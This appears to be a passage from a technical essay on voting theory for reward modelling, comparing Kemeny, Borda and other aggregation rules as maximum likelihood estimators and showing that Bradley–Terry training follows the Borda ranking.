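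When voters are no longer assumed to be equally accurate on every pair, the maximum likelihood rule loses Condorcet consistency. It also loses the independence property that stops a last-placed alternative from changing Kemeny's order of the others. Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon construct a profile of nine voters in which the majorities form the ranking ABCD, which agrees with 33 pairwise votes against 32 for BACD. However, B beats D by 7 to 2, while A beats D by only 5 to 4. If voters correctly order neighbours in the true ranking 60% of the time, alternatives two places apart 77% and those three places apart 84%, B's larger win over D makes BACD the most probable ranking. If D is removed, the estimate for the other three returns to ABC. The new rule is still Pareto optimal when the votes are rankings.

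The size of p matters here too. In the formula that Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon use for the nine voters, ABCD returns to first place once accuracy for neighbours passes about 70.5%. A developer may not have to determine how fast accuracy rises with distance for every prompt. With three options and a unique Kemeny ranking, the rate doesn't affect the estimate if the largest majority in the data favours that ranking's first option over its last. Condorcet's example doesn't meet this condition because its largest majority favours B over C, and C is in the middle of the Kemeny ranking.

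Distance in a ranking is a crude measure of how hard two alternatives are to compare, since neighbours can be nearly equal or far apart in quality. The Bradley–Terry model uses the gap in quality instead.

### Mistakes that come together

Young concedes that the realism of independent judgments can be questioned. Suppose an annotator ranks five responses and puts the worst one first because they overlooked its factual error. That one oversight reverses four pairs. The Mallows model treats the reversals as four separate mistakes, so with φ = 2/3 it makes the resulting ranking about 20% as probable as the correct one, against 67% for a ranking with one reversed pair. The Kemeny rule then counts all four reversals as evidence. Asking different people about different pairs would keep one person's oversight from reversing all four, but it wouldn't help if they all tended to miss the same error.

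Unequal skill is easier to handle, provided someone has measured it. The derivation still works with a separate pᵢ for each voter, and each of voter i's judgments gets the weight ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)). In Young's example of a central bank with five members, two have been right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. Each of the stronger members should have about 5.4 times the vote of a weaker one. Together, the two stronger members can outvote the other three, but one alone needs the support of two weaker members to win. For rankings, the result is a Kemeny rule with weighted judgments. The rule now depends on accuracy, so the developer needs a track record for each annotator, or at least an estimate of their accuracy.

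Some votes may not be honest attempts to identify the true ranking. Liu and Moitra warn that a single outlying vote can badly corrupt a maximum likelihood estimate. In Condorcet's profile, if two of the seventeen BCA voters reported ABC instead, the totals would swap to 104 for ABC and 100 for BCA, and A would move from last place to first. Liu and Moitra designed an estimator for the Mallows model that tolerates arbitrary votes from just under a tenth of the voters, even if those voters collude after seeing everyone else's rankings. The estimator recovers the true ranking only approximately, with an error bound that doesn't grow with the number of options.

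### The cost of computing the Kemeny ranking

The six rankings of three options are easy to check by hand. Nine options have 362,880 rankings, which a computer can still check one by one, but twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* notes that finding the Kemeny ranking, or even its winner, is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the number of options, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

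Many profiles are much easier than the worst case. If the majorities contain no cycle, sorting the options by majority gives the Kemeny ranking. If every option in one group beats every option outside it by majority, that group goes on top and the algorithm can rank the two parts separately. For the remaining cycles, Young writes the problem as an integer programme, with a yes-or-no variable for each ordered pair and constraints that rule out cycles. Even in 1994 he thought the computing time mostly didn't matter, though he was thinking of elections. Liu and Moitra point out that efficient algorithms succeed with high probability when the votes come from a Mallows model.

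There are also fast approximations, including a scheme that gets as close to the maximum number of agreements as the user wants but takes longer the closer it gets. A developer who only needs the best response should be careful with them. In Condorcet's profile, ABC achieves 96% of the maximum number of agreements, but its winner, A, is last in the Kemeny ranking.

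## Estimating the best response or the whole ranking

A developer who needs one good response to a prompt doesn't need the rest of the ranking. The top response in the Kemeny ranking isn't always the one most likely to be best. The Kemeny ranking is the most probable ranking, but it may be only slightly more probable than several others that all share a different top response.

This can happen with the five annotators, two of whom ranked X, Z, Y and three Y, X, Z. Suppose that all six rankings were equally likely beforehand and that each pairwise judgment is correct with probability p. Given the votes, the probability of a ranking is then proportional to x^s, where s is the number of judgments that agree with it and x = p/(1 − p). For p = 0.55:

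| Ranking | Agreements out of 15 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Y, X, Z | 11 | 29.4% |
| X, Y, Z | 10 | 24.1% |
| X, Z, Y | 9 | 19.7% |
| Y, Z, X | 6 | 10.8% |
| Z, Y, X | 5 | 8.8% |
| Z, X, Y | 4 | 7.2% |

X is more likely than Y to be the best response, even though the Kemeny ranking puts Y first. The two rankings with X on top have a combined probability of 43.8%, compared with 40.2% for the two with Y on top.

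### The crossover at 0.594

The probability that a response is best is proportional to the total weight of the rankings that put it first. This weight is x^10 + x^9 for X, x^11 + x^6 for Y, and x^5 + x^4 for Z. X has more weight than Y when x³ < x² + 1, which holds for p below about 0.594. Above that, Y is more likely to be best, by 47.4% to 46.5% at p = 0.6 and by 62% to 37% at p = 0.7. The response most likely to be best therefore depends on how reliable the annotators are, even though Y, X, Z is the most probable ranking at every p above one half.

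To be the best response, Y has to be better than both X and Z, and the annotators favoured it by only 3–2 each time. X beat Z 5–0, so whether X is best depends almost entirely on whether it is better than Y, to which it lost 3–2. When annotators are barely better than chance, a response with one 5–0 win and one 3–2 loss is more likely to be the best than a response with two 3–2 wins.

Y is also the Condorcet winner. Condorcet argued that a Condorcet winner, if one exists, is the alternative most likely to be best. Young pointed out that this isn't strictly true, because the Borda rule sometimes gives a better estimate.

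The choice also depends on the number of annotators. Suppose p is 0.55 and a second group of five submits the same rankings as the first. Each group alone would choose X, but the ten together would choose Y, because doubling the votes squares every weight, which favours the best-supported ranking. Choosing the most probable winner therefore violates reinforcement. With 100 annotators in the same proportions, the crossover falls to about 0.505, so X would be the better choice only if annotators were almost guessing.

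### The two limits

When p is just above one half, x is 1 plus a small number ε, and x^s is approximately 1 + εs. Each response tops the same number of rankings, so the most probable winner is the response for which the rankings it tops agree most with the votes on average. The average agreement is 9.5 for X, 8.5 for Y and 4.5 for Z.

These averages are the Borda scores plus a constant. Any ranking with X on top agrees with all seven judgments that X won and none of those it lost. Half of these rankings put Y above Z and half put Z above Y, so on average they agree with half of the five judgments between Y and Z. The average is therefore 7 + 2.5 for X and, by the same reasoning, 6 + 2.5 for Y and 2 + 2.5 for Z. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the argument works for any number of responses, so the response most likely to be best is the Borda winner when p is close enough to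 one half.

If some pairs get more comparisons than others, the same calculation selects the response with the largest surplus of wins over losses. A response that won 60 of its 100 comparisons would beat one that won 9 of 10. Using this surplus makes sense if each judgment is only slightly better than a coin toss, but a developer who expects accurate annotators should not use it.

As p approaches one, x grows without limit and the ranking with the most agreements outweighs all the others. With m responses, each is on top of (m − 1)! rankings, so a single extra agreement is always decisive once x exceeds (m − 1)!. This means p above two thirds for three responses and above 96% for five. The Kemeny winner often takes the lead at a much lower p, as it does here at 0.594. If several rankings tie for the most agreements, a response that is on top of more of them can have the larger sum.

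### When the truth itself may be a cycle

Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, credit Young with an example of both limits, in which the estimated best alternative is the Borda winner when p is near one half and the top of the most probable ranking when p is near one. According to *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, Young's analysis of the most likely winner appears to be flawed. Young meant to assume a true ranking but seems to have calculated as if the true order of each pair were independent of the others, which would allow the true orders to form a cycle. Such a cycle could arise if responses have several qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity, and different qualities decide different comparisons.

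If cycles are possible, the best response is the one that is truly better than every other, and there may not be one. The probability that a response is best is the product of its probabilities of being better than each of the others. For the five annotators with p = 0.6, this is 0.40 × 0.88 = 35.3% for X and 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.0% for Y, with a 24% chance that no response is best. The ratio between X and Y is the same as before because, with three responses, the two models give proportional weights to the responses at every p. The winner is therefore always the same under both models, and the crossover stays at 0.594.

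With four or more responses, the models can give different results. *Electing the Most Probable* gives an example with three voters, who rank the options ABCD, DABC and CDBA. A and D each win two contests and lose one, all by 2–1, so they are equally likely to be best if the true pairwise comparisons can form a cycle. If those comparisons must form a ranking, D is more likely to be best at every p above one half. This is because the majorities among A, B and C agree with the ranking ABC, which can be placed below D, while the majorities among B, C and D form a cycle, so any ranking with A on top must contradict at least one of them.

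For p near one half, both models choose a Borda winner. For p near one, the cyclic model follows Tideman's rule, which adds up the margins of a response's defeats and picks the response with the smallest total. A developer who believes there is a true ranking would want the Kemeny winner instead, but finding the most probable winner is NP-hard under the ranking model and takes only polynomial time under the cyclic model. The two models rarely disagreed in simulations with five or seven voters and options, so the cyclic model can serve as a fast approximation.

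### Unknown accuracy

Usually nobody knows p. A developer could estimate it as the share of pairwise votes that agree with the Kemeny ranking, which is 11/15, or 73%, for the five annotators. This probably overstates their accuracy, since that ranking was chosen to fit their votes. *Electing the Most Probable* instead suggests returning every response that is most likely to be best at some value of p. For the five annotators, this rule returns X and Y. For Condorcet's sixty voters, it returns only B, so their accuracy doesn't affect the choice. In the simulations, the rule returned a single response more than 80% of the time.

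A developer who needs a single winner can average over p. If every value between 0.5 and 1 is equally likely and the pairwise judgments are independent, Y is best with probability 59% and X with probability 36%. With a prior concentrated near one half, X would be the most likely to be best.

*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong et al., 2025) gives a method for choosing a voting rule without assuming a noise model. The method repeatedly splits the voters into two random groups and picks the rule whose results for the two groups differ least. In tests on votes generated from known noise models, it selected the maximum likelihood rule where possible. But the tested version compares whole rankings, and the rule that ranks most consistently may not be the best at finding the top response. The method also can't detect an error that most annotators share, because both groups will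 make it.

Some developers may only want to know whether the votes give enough evidence to rule out a response. *Optimal Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Social Choice* (Xia, 2020) works out when a most powerful test for this exists under the Mallows model and Condorcet's model. Such a test may be more useful than naming a winner when two responses are as close as 47.4% and 46.5%.

### Choosing a loss function

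Choosing the most probable ranking and choosing the most probable winner are two cases of a more general method. In *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014) start with a noise model, a set of possible decisions and a loss function, which specifies how bad each decision would be for each possible truth. They then use the votes to calculate the probability of each possible truth and choose the decision with the lowest expected loss.

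If the decision is a ranking, every wrong ranking costs the same and all rankings were equally likely beforehand, this gives the maximum likelihood ranking. If the decision is one response and every response except the best costs the same, it gives the most probable winner. Other losses give other answers for the same five annotators:

| Loss | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1 unless the whole ranking is correct | Y, X, Z at every p |
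| 1 for each pair in the wrong order | X, Y, Z for p below about 0.584, then Y, X, Z |
| 1 unless the chosen response is the best | X for p below about 0.594, then Y |
| 1 for each response better than the chosen one | X for p below about 0.653, then Y |

Under the second loss, even a developer who wants a whole ranking may not want the most probable one. That ranking has the best chance of being entirely correct, but another can have fewer pairs in the wrong order on average. The last loss puts more weight on avoiding bad responses. At p = 0.6, Y is slightly more likely than X to be the best, but it also has a 21% chance of being the worst, against 9% for X. X is therefore the better choice for a developer who would be satisfied with the second-best response.

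Azari Soufiani and colleagues compare the most probable winner with the Kemeny winner. Under the Mallows model, the rule that picks the most probable winner is monotone but violates the majority axiom, Condorcet consistency and reinforcement. They report that it violates the majority axiom and Condorcet consistency for p above about 0.586. The five annotators are an example of both failures for every p from 0.5 to 0.594. If the labels are evidence and the noise model is right, these violations are acceptable, because a rule that always elected the majority's favourite would find the best response less often. The violations are harder to accept if the labels are preferences, because the annotators could reasonably object that most of them ranked Y first.

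The choice between these two rules matters less when there are many votes. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that if the votes come from a Mallows model, the probability that both rules pick the same winner approaches 1 as the number of votes grows.

### Choosing several responses

Sometimes a developer can examine a few responses closely and only needs the best one to be among them. Procaccia and colleagues began with this problem in EteRNA, an online game whose players design RNA molecules. Players propose thousands of designs each week, but a laboratory can synthesise only a few and then see which of those is best.

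Only one response can be the best, so the probability that a set contains it is the sum of its members' probabilities. The developer should therefore take the k responses that are individually most likely to be best. These can differ from the top k of the Kemeny ranking. For Condorcet's sixty voters, the Kemeny ranking is BCA, but with p = 0.6 the probability of being best is 83.7% for B, 16.2% for A and less than 0.1% for C. Although A is last in the Kemeny ranking, it is almost certainly the best option if B isn't, so the set {A, B} contains the best option with probability 99.9%, compared with about 84% for {B, C}.

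The right set would be different if the developer wanted the two best options. At p = 0.6, B and C are the true top two with probability 82%, while the probability for A and B is 18%. Procaccia and colleagues treat finding the true top k as a separate objective, which would suit a manager choosing several workers for identical jobs. Their third objective is to get the top k in the right order, which would suit a search engine.

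Procaccia and colleagues prove that all three objectives are NP-hard, but the solutions become simple when p is near one half. If the votes are rankings, the k responses with the highest Borda scores are best for the first two objectives. For the third, the best ordered list is the one that agrees with the most judgments, counting only pairs whose order it determines, including pairs of a listed and an unlisted response. Judgments between two unlisted responses average out, as in the derivation of the Borda limit. With k = 1 this count is the Borda score, and with k = m it is the number of agreements in the Kemeny rule.

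The simple methods also did well at more realistic noise levels. In experiments by Procaccia and colleagues, these methods performed almost as well as the optimal solution where it could be computed, but taking the top k from the most probable ranking performed poorly.

Annotators may also just mark each response as acceptable or not. *Evaluating Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting in Terms of Robustness to Noise* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for such votes in which the truth is a set of k responses. Each annotator approves each response in the set with probability p and each other response with probability 1 − p. The maximum likelihood set is the k responses with the most approvals, and no ranking is needed.

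### What a reward model is for

In best-of-n sampling, a language model produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. For that prompt and those n responses, only the top of the ranking matters, so rewards of 2, 1 and 0 lead to the same choice as rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0. A suitable target is therefore the response most likely to be best, or the one with the lowest expected loss if some errors are worse than others.

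However, developers reuse a reward model on new samples. If the best response overall is missing from a sample, the model has to identify the best of the responses in that sample. If the sample size n is two, any two responses might appear together, so the model needs to order every pair correctly.

Training a language model against the reward also uses the sizes of the gaps. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result gives each response a probability proportional to

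(starting probability) × exp(r / β)

where r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If three responses start out equally likely and β is 1, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 lead to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0 lead to 49%, 44% and 7%. The ranking is the same, but the second-best response appears almost twice as often.

Neither a Kemeny ranking nor the name of the most probable winner includes these reward differences. A developer who trains a language model this way needs to estimate them, using a loss function that penalises errors in their size as well as their sign.

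## Checking whether a voting rule has a noise model

A developer often starts with a rule that is already in use or comes with a training objective. Conitzer and Sandholm worked out how to reason backwards from the rule to a noise model. To show that a rule is a maximum likelihood estimator, they construct a noise model that leads to it. To show that it isn't one, they find votes on which the rule gives results that no maximum likelihood estimator could. They check each rule separately for picking the best response and for ranking all the responses, and the answers can differ.

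### Why the votes must be independent

The rule that elects the response with the fewest first places is absurd, but it is the maximum likelihood estimator under some noise model. Suppose that when X is the best response, annotators can produce only profiles in which X wins under this rule, and that the same holds for every other response. An observed profile then has positive probability only if the rule's winner is the best response, so the winner is the maximum likelihood estimate.

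Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the same construction works for every voting rule, so asking whether a rule has a noise model is uninformative unless we exclude models like this one. Here, annotators would have to coordinate their votes so that the rule always picked the correct outcome. Requiring all annotators to behave alike isn't enough to exclude such models, because the construction can treat annotators symmetrically whenever the rule does. We also have to require that votes be independent given the correct outcome.

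### Noise models for scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a response a fixed number of points for each position in a vote. Plurality, Borda and veto (one point for every position except the last) are all scoring rules, and Conitzer and Sandholm show that every scoring rule has a noise model. If w is the best response, they make the probability of a vote proportional to 2 raised to the number of points that the vote gives w. With three responses, two of the six rankings put w in each position, so under Borda the weights of the six rankings add up to 14:

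| Position of the best response | Borda points | Weight of each ranking | Probability of this position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 4 | 8/14 = 57% |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 4/14 = 29% |
| Last | 0 | 1 | 2/14 = 14% |

Two of the five annotators from earlier ranked X, Z, Y and three ranked Y, X, Z. The probability of their votes, multiplied by 14⁵, is 4² × 2³ = 128 if X is best, 1² × 4³ = 64 if Y is best and 2² × 1³ = 4 if Z is best. These numbers are 2⁷, 2⁶ and 2², and the exponents are the Borda scores. Each extra Borda point doubles the probability of the votes, so the Borda winner is always the maximum likelihood estimate.

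Any base above 1 would work as well as 2, and a larger base means more accurate annotators. Pivato notes that this noise model is equivalent to one that Young proposed in 1986, in which an annotator judges each pair that includes the best response correctly with probability p, and tosses a coin for every other pair. If we discard votes that contain cycles, the base is p/(1 − p), so a base of 2 corresponds to p = 2/3. This model could suit a maths problem with one correct answer and several wrong ones that nobody has a reason to rank, but it doesn't suit a comparison of three essays well, because annotators can usually tell the second-best from the worst.

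The construction for whole rankings is similar. With three responses, Conitzer and Sandholm raise 3 to the points that a vote gives the truly best response, 2 to the points it gives the second and 1 to the points it gives the last, then multiply the results to get the vote's weight. If the true ranking is ABC, the Borda version gives the vote ABC a weight of 3² × 2¹ = 18 and the vote BAC a weight of 3¹ × 2² = 12. The product of all the votes' weights is largest when the ranking lists the responses in order of their total scores, because the largest base then has the largest exponent.

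The factors 3, 2 and 1 are arbitrary. They give annotators a 25% chance of swapping the top two responses and a 19% chance of swapping the bottom two, a difference the Borda rule doesn't require. Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia (2009), in *Preference Functions that Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, used evenly spaced scores, which amount to factors of 4, 2 and 1 and make both probabilities 22%. This gives the noise model from which Truchon derived the Borda ranking, but without the cyclic votes.

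### Single transferable vote

Single transferable vote (STV) eliminates the response with the fewest first places, passes those votes to each annotator's next choice, and repeats until one response is left. Reversing the order of elimination gives a ranking.

Conitzer and Sandholm built a noise model for STV out of penalties. Suppose that the true ranking is ABC. A vote's weight is multiplied by k₃ if it puts C first, and by k₂ if it puts B first once C is removed. Both penalties are below one, and k₃ is much smaller than k₂. The most probable ranking therefore has as few k₃ penalties as possible, so it puts last the response with the fewest first places, which is the one STV eliminates first. Among the rankings that still qualify, the most probable has the fewest k₂ penalties, so it puts second to last the response with the fewest first places after that elimination, which is the one STV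 eliminates next.

For this to work, a single k₃ penalty has to outweigh all the k₂ penalties that could count against it. With 100 votes, k₃ = k₂¹⁰⁰ is small enough. If k₃ is 0.1, k₂ is about 0.977, and an annotator puts the best response first 48% of the time, the second-best 47% and the worst 5%. Such annotators can easily spot the worst response but can hardly tell the other two apart. With 1,000 votes and the same k₃, k₃ = k₂¹⁰⁰⁰ implies that annotators are even worse at telling the top two apart, although hiring more annotators shouldn't change how well each one judges. Conitzer and colleagues proved that no fixed noise model gives STV for every number of votes, so STV is a maximum likelihood estimator of the ranking only if the number of votes has an upper limit.

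### The reinforcement test

Conitzer and Sandholm use the reinforcement axiom to show that a rule has no noise model. Suppose that outcome s makes the votes of one group most probable, and also makes the votes of a second group most probable. Because votes are independent given the truth,

P(all the votes | s) = P(first group's votes | s) × P(second group's votes | s)

No other outcome makes either factor larger, so none makes the product larger. If s is the only best outcome for one group, it is also the only best outcome for both together. So a rule that returns s for each group separately but something else for the two together can't be a maximum likelihood estimator under any noise model.

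STV fails this test when the outcome is a winner. Conitzer and Sandholm give two groups of thirteen voters:

| Group | Votes | First places | Eliminated first | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 CAB, 4 ABC, 6 BAC | A 4, B 6, C 3 | C | A beats B 7–6 |
| Second | 3 BAC, 4 ACB, 6 CAB | A 4, B 3, C 6 | B | A beats C 7–6 |
| Together | all 26 | A 8, B 9, C 9 | A | B and C tie 13–13 |

A wins in each group but is eliminated first when the groups are combined. In each group, a rival of A's was eliminated early and three of that rival's votes transferred to A. In the combined vote, B and C each have enough first places to survive the first round, so A never receives those votes. The example doesn't count against STV as an estimator of rankings, because the two groups produce different rankings, ABC in the first and ACB in the second.

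Four other common rules fail this check, both for winners and for rankings. The Bucklin rule counts how many annotators place a response in their top one, then their top two and so on, and elects the first response to be counted by more than half of them. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, the rule gives the ranking ABCDE for a group of three annotators and also for a group of four. When the two groups vote together, five of the seven annotators have B in their top two and only four have A, so the rule ranks B first.

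The other three rules depend only on pairwise majorities, so counterexamples to them are easier to construct. Adding the votes ABCD and DCAB raises A's margin over B by two and leaves every other margin unchanged. With pairs of votes like this, one can choose any even margins first and then find votes that produce them.

- Copeland counts a narrow win the same as a landslide. When two groups are combined, a large majority in one can therefore reverse a narrow majority in the other. In the counterexample both groups rank A above B, and together they rank B above A.
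- Maximin ranks responses by their worst pairwise result. In both groups the worst defeats of A, B, C and D are by 6, 8, 10 and 12 votes, so both rank them ABCD. When the groups are combined, some of these defeats cancel out. C's worst defeat is then by only 2 votes and A's is by 4, so C wins.
- Ranked pairs accepts majorities from the largest down and skips any that contradict those it has already accepted. Both groups prefer D to A by majority, but the rule skips this result because larger majorities have already put A above D. In the combined votes, D's majority over A is the largest of all, and A falls from first place to last.

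These three rules are Condorcet consistent, so they were bound to violate reinforcement as rules for picking winners. The same fact excludes Kemeny as a maximum likelihood estimator of the best response, even though it is one for rankings. With Kemeny added and STV corrected, the classification is:

| Rule | Noise model for the best response | Noise model for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda, veto and other scoring rules | Yes | Yes |
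| Kemeny | No | Yes |
| STV | No | Only with a limit on the number of votes |
| Bucklin, Copeland, maximin, ranked pairs | No | No |
| Borda's winner first, then the others in Copeland order | Yes | No |

The last row is an instance of a hybrid rule. Conitzer and Sandholm use this hybrid to show that a voting rule can have a noise model for its winner without having one for its ranking.

A rule with a "no" in the table can still be statistically useful. The last section's rule, which picks the response most likely to be best, is the best way to find the top response under its assumptions. But it violates reinforcement, so it too has no noise model of the kind that Conitzer and Sandholm allow. Its votes are independent given the whole true ranking, but not given only that X is best, because they all still depend on the true order of Y and Z.

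### Which rules have a noise model

Conitzer and colleagues described the whole class of rules for rankings. They define a ranking scoring function as a rule in which each vote gives points to every possible ranking and the ranking with the most points wins. A rule that treats all responses alike has a noise model if and only if it is a ranking scoring function. To go from the noise model to the points, take logarithms. To go the other way, let s(v, r) be the points that vote v gives ranking r, and set

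P(v | r) = 2^s(v, r) / Z

The same constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one for every r because the voting rule treats all responses alike.

Without that symmetry, the equivalence fails. A rule that ignores the votes and always returns ABC is a ranking scoring function, since every vote can give ABC one point and the other rankings none. But it has no noise model. The probabilities of all votes sum to one whether ABC or CBA is true, so some vote must be at least as probable under CBA as under ABC. If that were the only vote cast, ABC couldn't be the only maximum likelihood estimate.

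If a noise model for estimating the best response treats all responses alike, the probability of a vote can depend only on where the vote ranks the best response. The logarithm of that probability gives a number of points for each position, so the estimator is a scoring rule. Smith in 1973 and Young in 1975 had already derived this class of rules from axioms. They showed that scoring rules are the only rules for choosing winners that treat responses alike and satisfy reinforcement and continuity (roughly, that tiny changes in vote shares don't cause jumps in the outcome, except at ties).

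Pivato extended the equivalence to votes and outcomes of any kind. His scoring rules are broader than the usual ones because each vote can give any number of points to each outcome. Such a rule is a maximum likelihood estimator if it is balanced, meaning that the exponentials of the points, summed over all possible votes, give the same total for every outcome. For example, approval voting is balanced, and in its noise model annotators approve the best response with probability above one half and toss a coin for each of the others.

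Pivato also showed that a rule that picks a winner and treats all annotators alike and all responses alike has a noise model if and only if it satisfies reinforcement and a second axiom, overwhelming majority. This axiom requires that a large enough group decides the outcome against any fixed smaller group, which can at most break ties. Conitzer and colleagues had conjectured a similar criterion for rankings, with continuity as the second axiom.

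### The distance to a consensus

Other work explains voting rules as searches for the nearest consensus. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko compared this approach with maximum likelihood in *Good Rationalizations of Voting Rules* (2010). A rule fits the approach if it elects the winner of the closest profile in which everyone agrees, where distance measures how much the votes would have to change. As with noise models, the approach excludes almost nothing without restrictions, because almost any rule fits under some measure of distance. Elkind and colleagues therefore concentrate on distances that measure the change in each vote separately and then combine the results.

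Kemeny and Borda both count swaps of neighbouring responses in the votes. Kemeny minimises the swaps needed to make all the votes identical, while Borda minimises the swaps needed to make all annotators agree on first place. In the five-annotator profile, four swaps would turn every vote into YXZ and five would turn every vote into XYZ, so Kemeny chooses Y. But three swaps would put X first in every vote and four would put Y first, so Borda chooses X.

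Elkind and colleagues rank Kemeny highest because one function serves as both its distance and its noise model. Plurality is a close second because it has both explanations but needs a different function for each. Borda is weaker because its notion of agreement covers only first place, and STV fails because it has no suitable distance of this kind. I don't think this limit counts for much against Borda when a developer needs only one response, since only agreement on first place matters then.

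### The objection that the noise model is contrived

Conitzer and Sandholm chose the number 2 and its exponents so that the calculation would return the scoring rule they began with, so defending the rule by pointing to the noise model would be circular. Elkind and colleagues find Kemeny's noise model extremely natural but see no simple interpretation for the one built for scoring rules. Pivato likewise warns that a rule can have an implausible statistical model.

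Conitzer and Sandholm had a more modest aim. They wanted to expose a rule's assumptions so that people could question and change them. They didn't claim that their own noise models were reasonable, and left that question for future research. Similarly, when a rule has only a contrived noise model, Liu and Moitra see this as a sign that a modified rule might have a better one.

This reply is convincing when the rule nearly determines the noise model. Pivato proves that the noise model is nearly unique if any two outcomes can tie for first place and the rule applies to any number of votes. When Borda is used to pick a winner, any noise model that treats responses alike must follow the pattern in the first table, where each step down multiplies the probability by the same factor. Using Borda therefore means assuming that the difference between first and second place is as strong evidence as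 the difference between second and last.

Borda's noise model was contrived, but a developer can test it by measuring how often annotators put the correct response in each position on questions with known answers. Suppose that on a set of verified maths problems with three responses each, annotators put the correct one first 60% of the time, second 22% and last 18%. The probability falls by a factor of 2.7 from first place to second, but only 1.2 from second to last, so Borda's assumption that the two factors are equal is wrong. The logarithms of these frequencies, rescaled to run from 2 to 0, give 2 points for first place, 0.33 for second and 0 for last. Under this scoring, the five annotators give Y 6 points and X about 5, so the winner changes from X to Y.

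A noise model can also explain how a rule treats a particular vote. The rule that minimises squared distances gave BAC for Young's 41 voters, although 21 of them reported ABC and only 11 reported CBA. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) classes this rule as a ranking scoring function, so it has a noise model, in which a vote with d reversed pairs has probability proportional to φ^(d²). With φ = 2/3, a completely reversed vote is 2.6% as probable as a correct one, compared with 30% under the Mallows model, so the 11 reversed votes are strong evidence against ABC. If a few annotators misread the scale and submit their rankings upside down, such votes are much more common than this model assumes, and a developer who suspects this should avoid squaring the distances.

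Pivato finds that treating the median score as the most probable true score can require a strange prior belief. Suppose that 500 annotators score a response on a fine scale from −1 to 1, and that the probability of a score falls a hundredfold for each unit of distance from the truth. The median is then the most probable true score only if the developer already believed that the true score was close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. With more annotators, that belief must be even more concentrated around zero. A belief about a response should not depend on how many people will score it, so the median needs some other justification here.

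Inspection is less decisive when several noise models lead to the same rule. For Borda rankings, evidence against the noise model with factors 3, 2 and 1 would not count against the one with factors 4, 2 and 1. A noise model also can't establish that there is a correct answer, since the points that a vote gives to an outcome could be utilities instead. In *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting*, Nathan (2023) treats variants of approval voting both as maximum likelihood estimators and as ways to maximise utility. Berker and colleagues warn that the assumption of a ground truth may be fundamentally flawed in AI alignment, where people legitimately disagree. If the labels are preferences, the lack of a noise model is no reason to reject Copeland or ranked pairs.

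Most of these results concern annotators who rank every response, but reward models usually learn from separate comparisons. Xia and Conitzer's *A Maximum Likelihood Approach towards Aggregating Partial Orders* extends the method to annotators who order only some of the responses. It shows that noise models with independent pairwise comparisons correspond to a class of rules that generalises both Kemeny and Borda, so knowing only that the comparisons are independent isn't enough for a developer to choose between the two.

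## Finding the voting rule inside Bradley–Terry training

A developer can compute both the Kemeny and the Borda ranking from pairwise comparisons. The Bradley–Terry loss determines which one a reward model follows, because it contains a specific formula for how often annotators err. Under conditions that real training only partly meets, the model follows the Borda ranking.

### The loss and its minimum

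Take one prompt and a fixed set of responses. Let p(a, b) be the share of annotators who prefer a to b, so that p(a, b) + p(b, a) = 1, and let σ be the logistic function. If annotators compare every pair equally often, Bradley–Terry training minimises

L(r) = −Σ [p(a, b) ln σ(r(a) − r(b)) + p(b, a) ln σ(r(b) − r(a))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. This is the negative of the log-likelihood, so the rewards that minimise it are the maximum likelihood estimates.

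To find the minimum, change one reward, r(a), and leave the others alone. The slope of ln σ(t) is 1 − σ(t). Writing σ for σ(r(a) − r(b)) and p for p(a, b), the pair a, b therefore contributes

−p(1 − σ) + (1 − p)σ = σ − p

to the slope of the loss. This is the fitted probability that a beats b, minus the observed share. At the minimum the contributions from all of a's opponents add up to zero, so

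Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b)

with both sums over the opponents b. Dividing by the number of opponents gives a's average probability of winning on each side, fitted on the left and observed on the right. The observed average is a's Borda score.

The remaining step is to show that a higher Borda score means a higher reward. Adding one half to both sides, as if a had also tied with itself, makes the left side f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over every response c, including a. Because the sum now covers every response, f is the same function whichever response a is. Since σ is strictly increasing, f is too, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues give a version of this proof.

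The proof does not require the Bradley–Terry model to be true. The shares p(a, b) can be any numbers, as long as the two for each pair add up to one. The majorities can even form a cycle, which no set of rewards can reproduce. The majorities of Condorcet's sixty voters formed such a cycle, and Bradley–Terry training on their votes gives rewards of about 0.20 for B, −0.04 for A and −0.16 for C, which puts the candidates in the Borda order.

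### Rewards for the five annotators

For the five annotators, if we set Y's reward to zero, training gives X about 0.305 and Z about −1.241. The fitted probabilities are quite different from the observed shares:

| Comparison | Observed share | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 40% | 57.6% |
| Y over Z | 60% | 77.6% |
| Z over X | 0% | 17.6% |

The fitted model gives X a 58% chance of beating Y, although 60% of the annotators prefer Y. More data in the same proportions wouldn't correct this. The model still matches each option's average win rate in the data exactly, at 70% for X, 60% for Y and 20% for Z.

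All three fitted probabilities are 17.6 points above the observed shares. X gains 17.6 points against Y and loses 17.6 against Z, so its average doesn't change, and the same is true of Y and Z. Because shifts around a cycle like this leave the averages unchanged, many tables of pairwise probabilities have the same Borda scores, and training picks one of them. Fang and colleagues report Joe's 1988 result that, among tables with the same average scores, the Bradley–Terry table has the greatest total entropy, meaning that its predictions for individual contests are the least certain overall.

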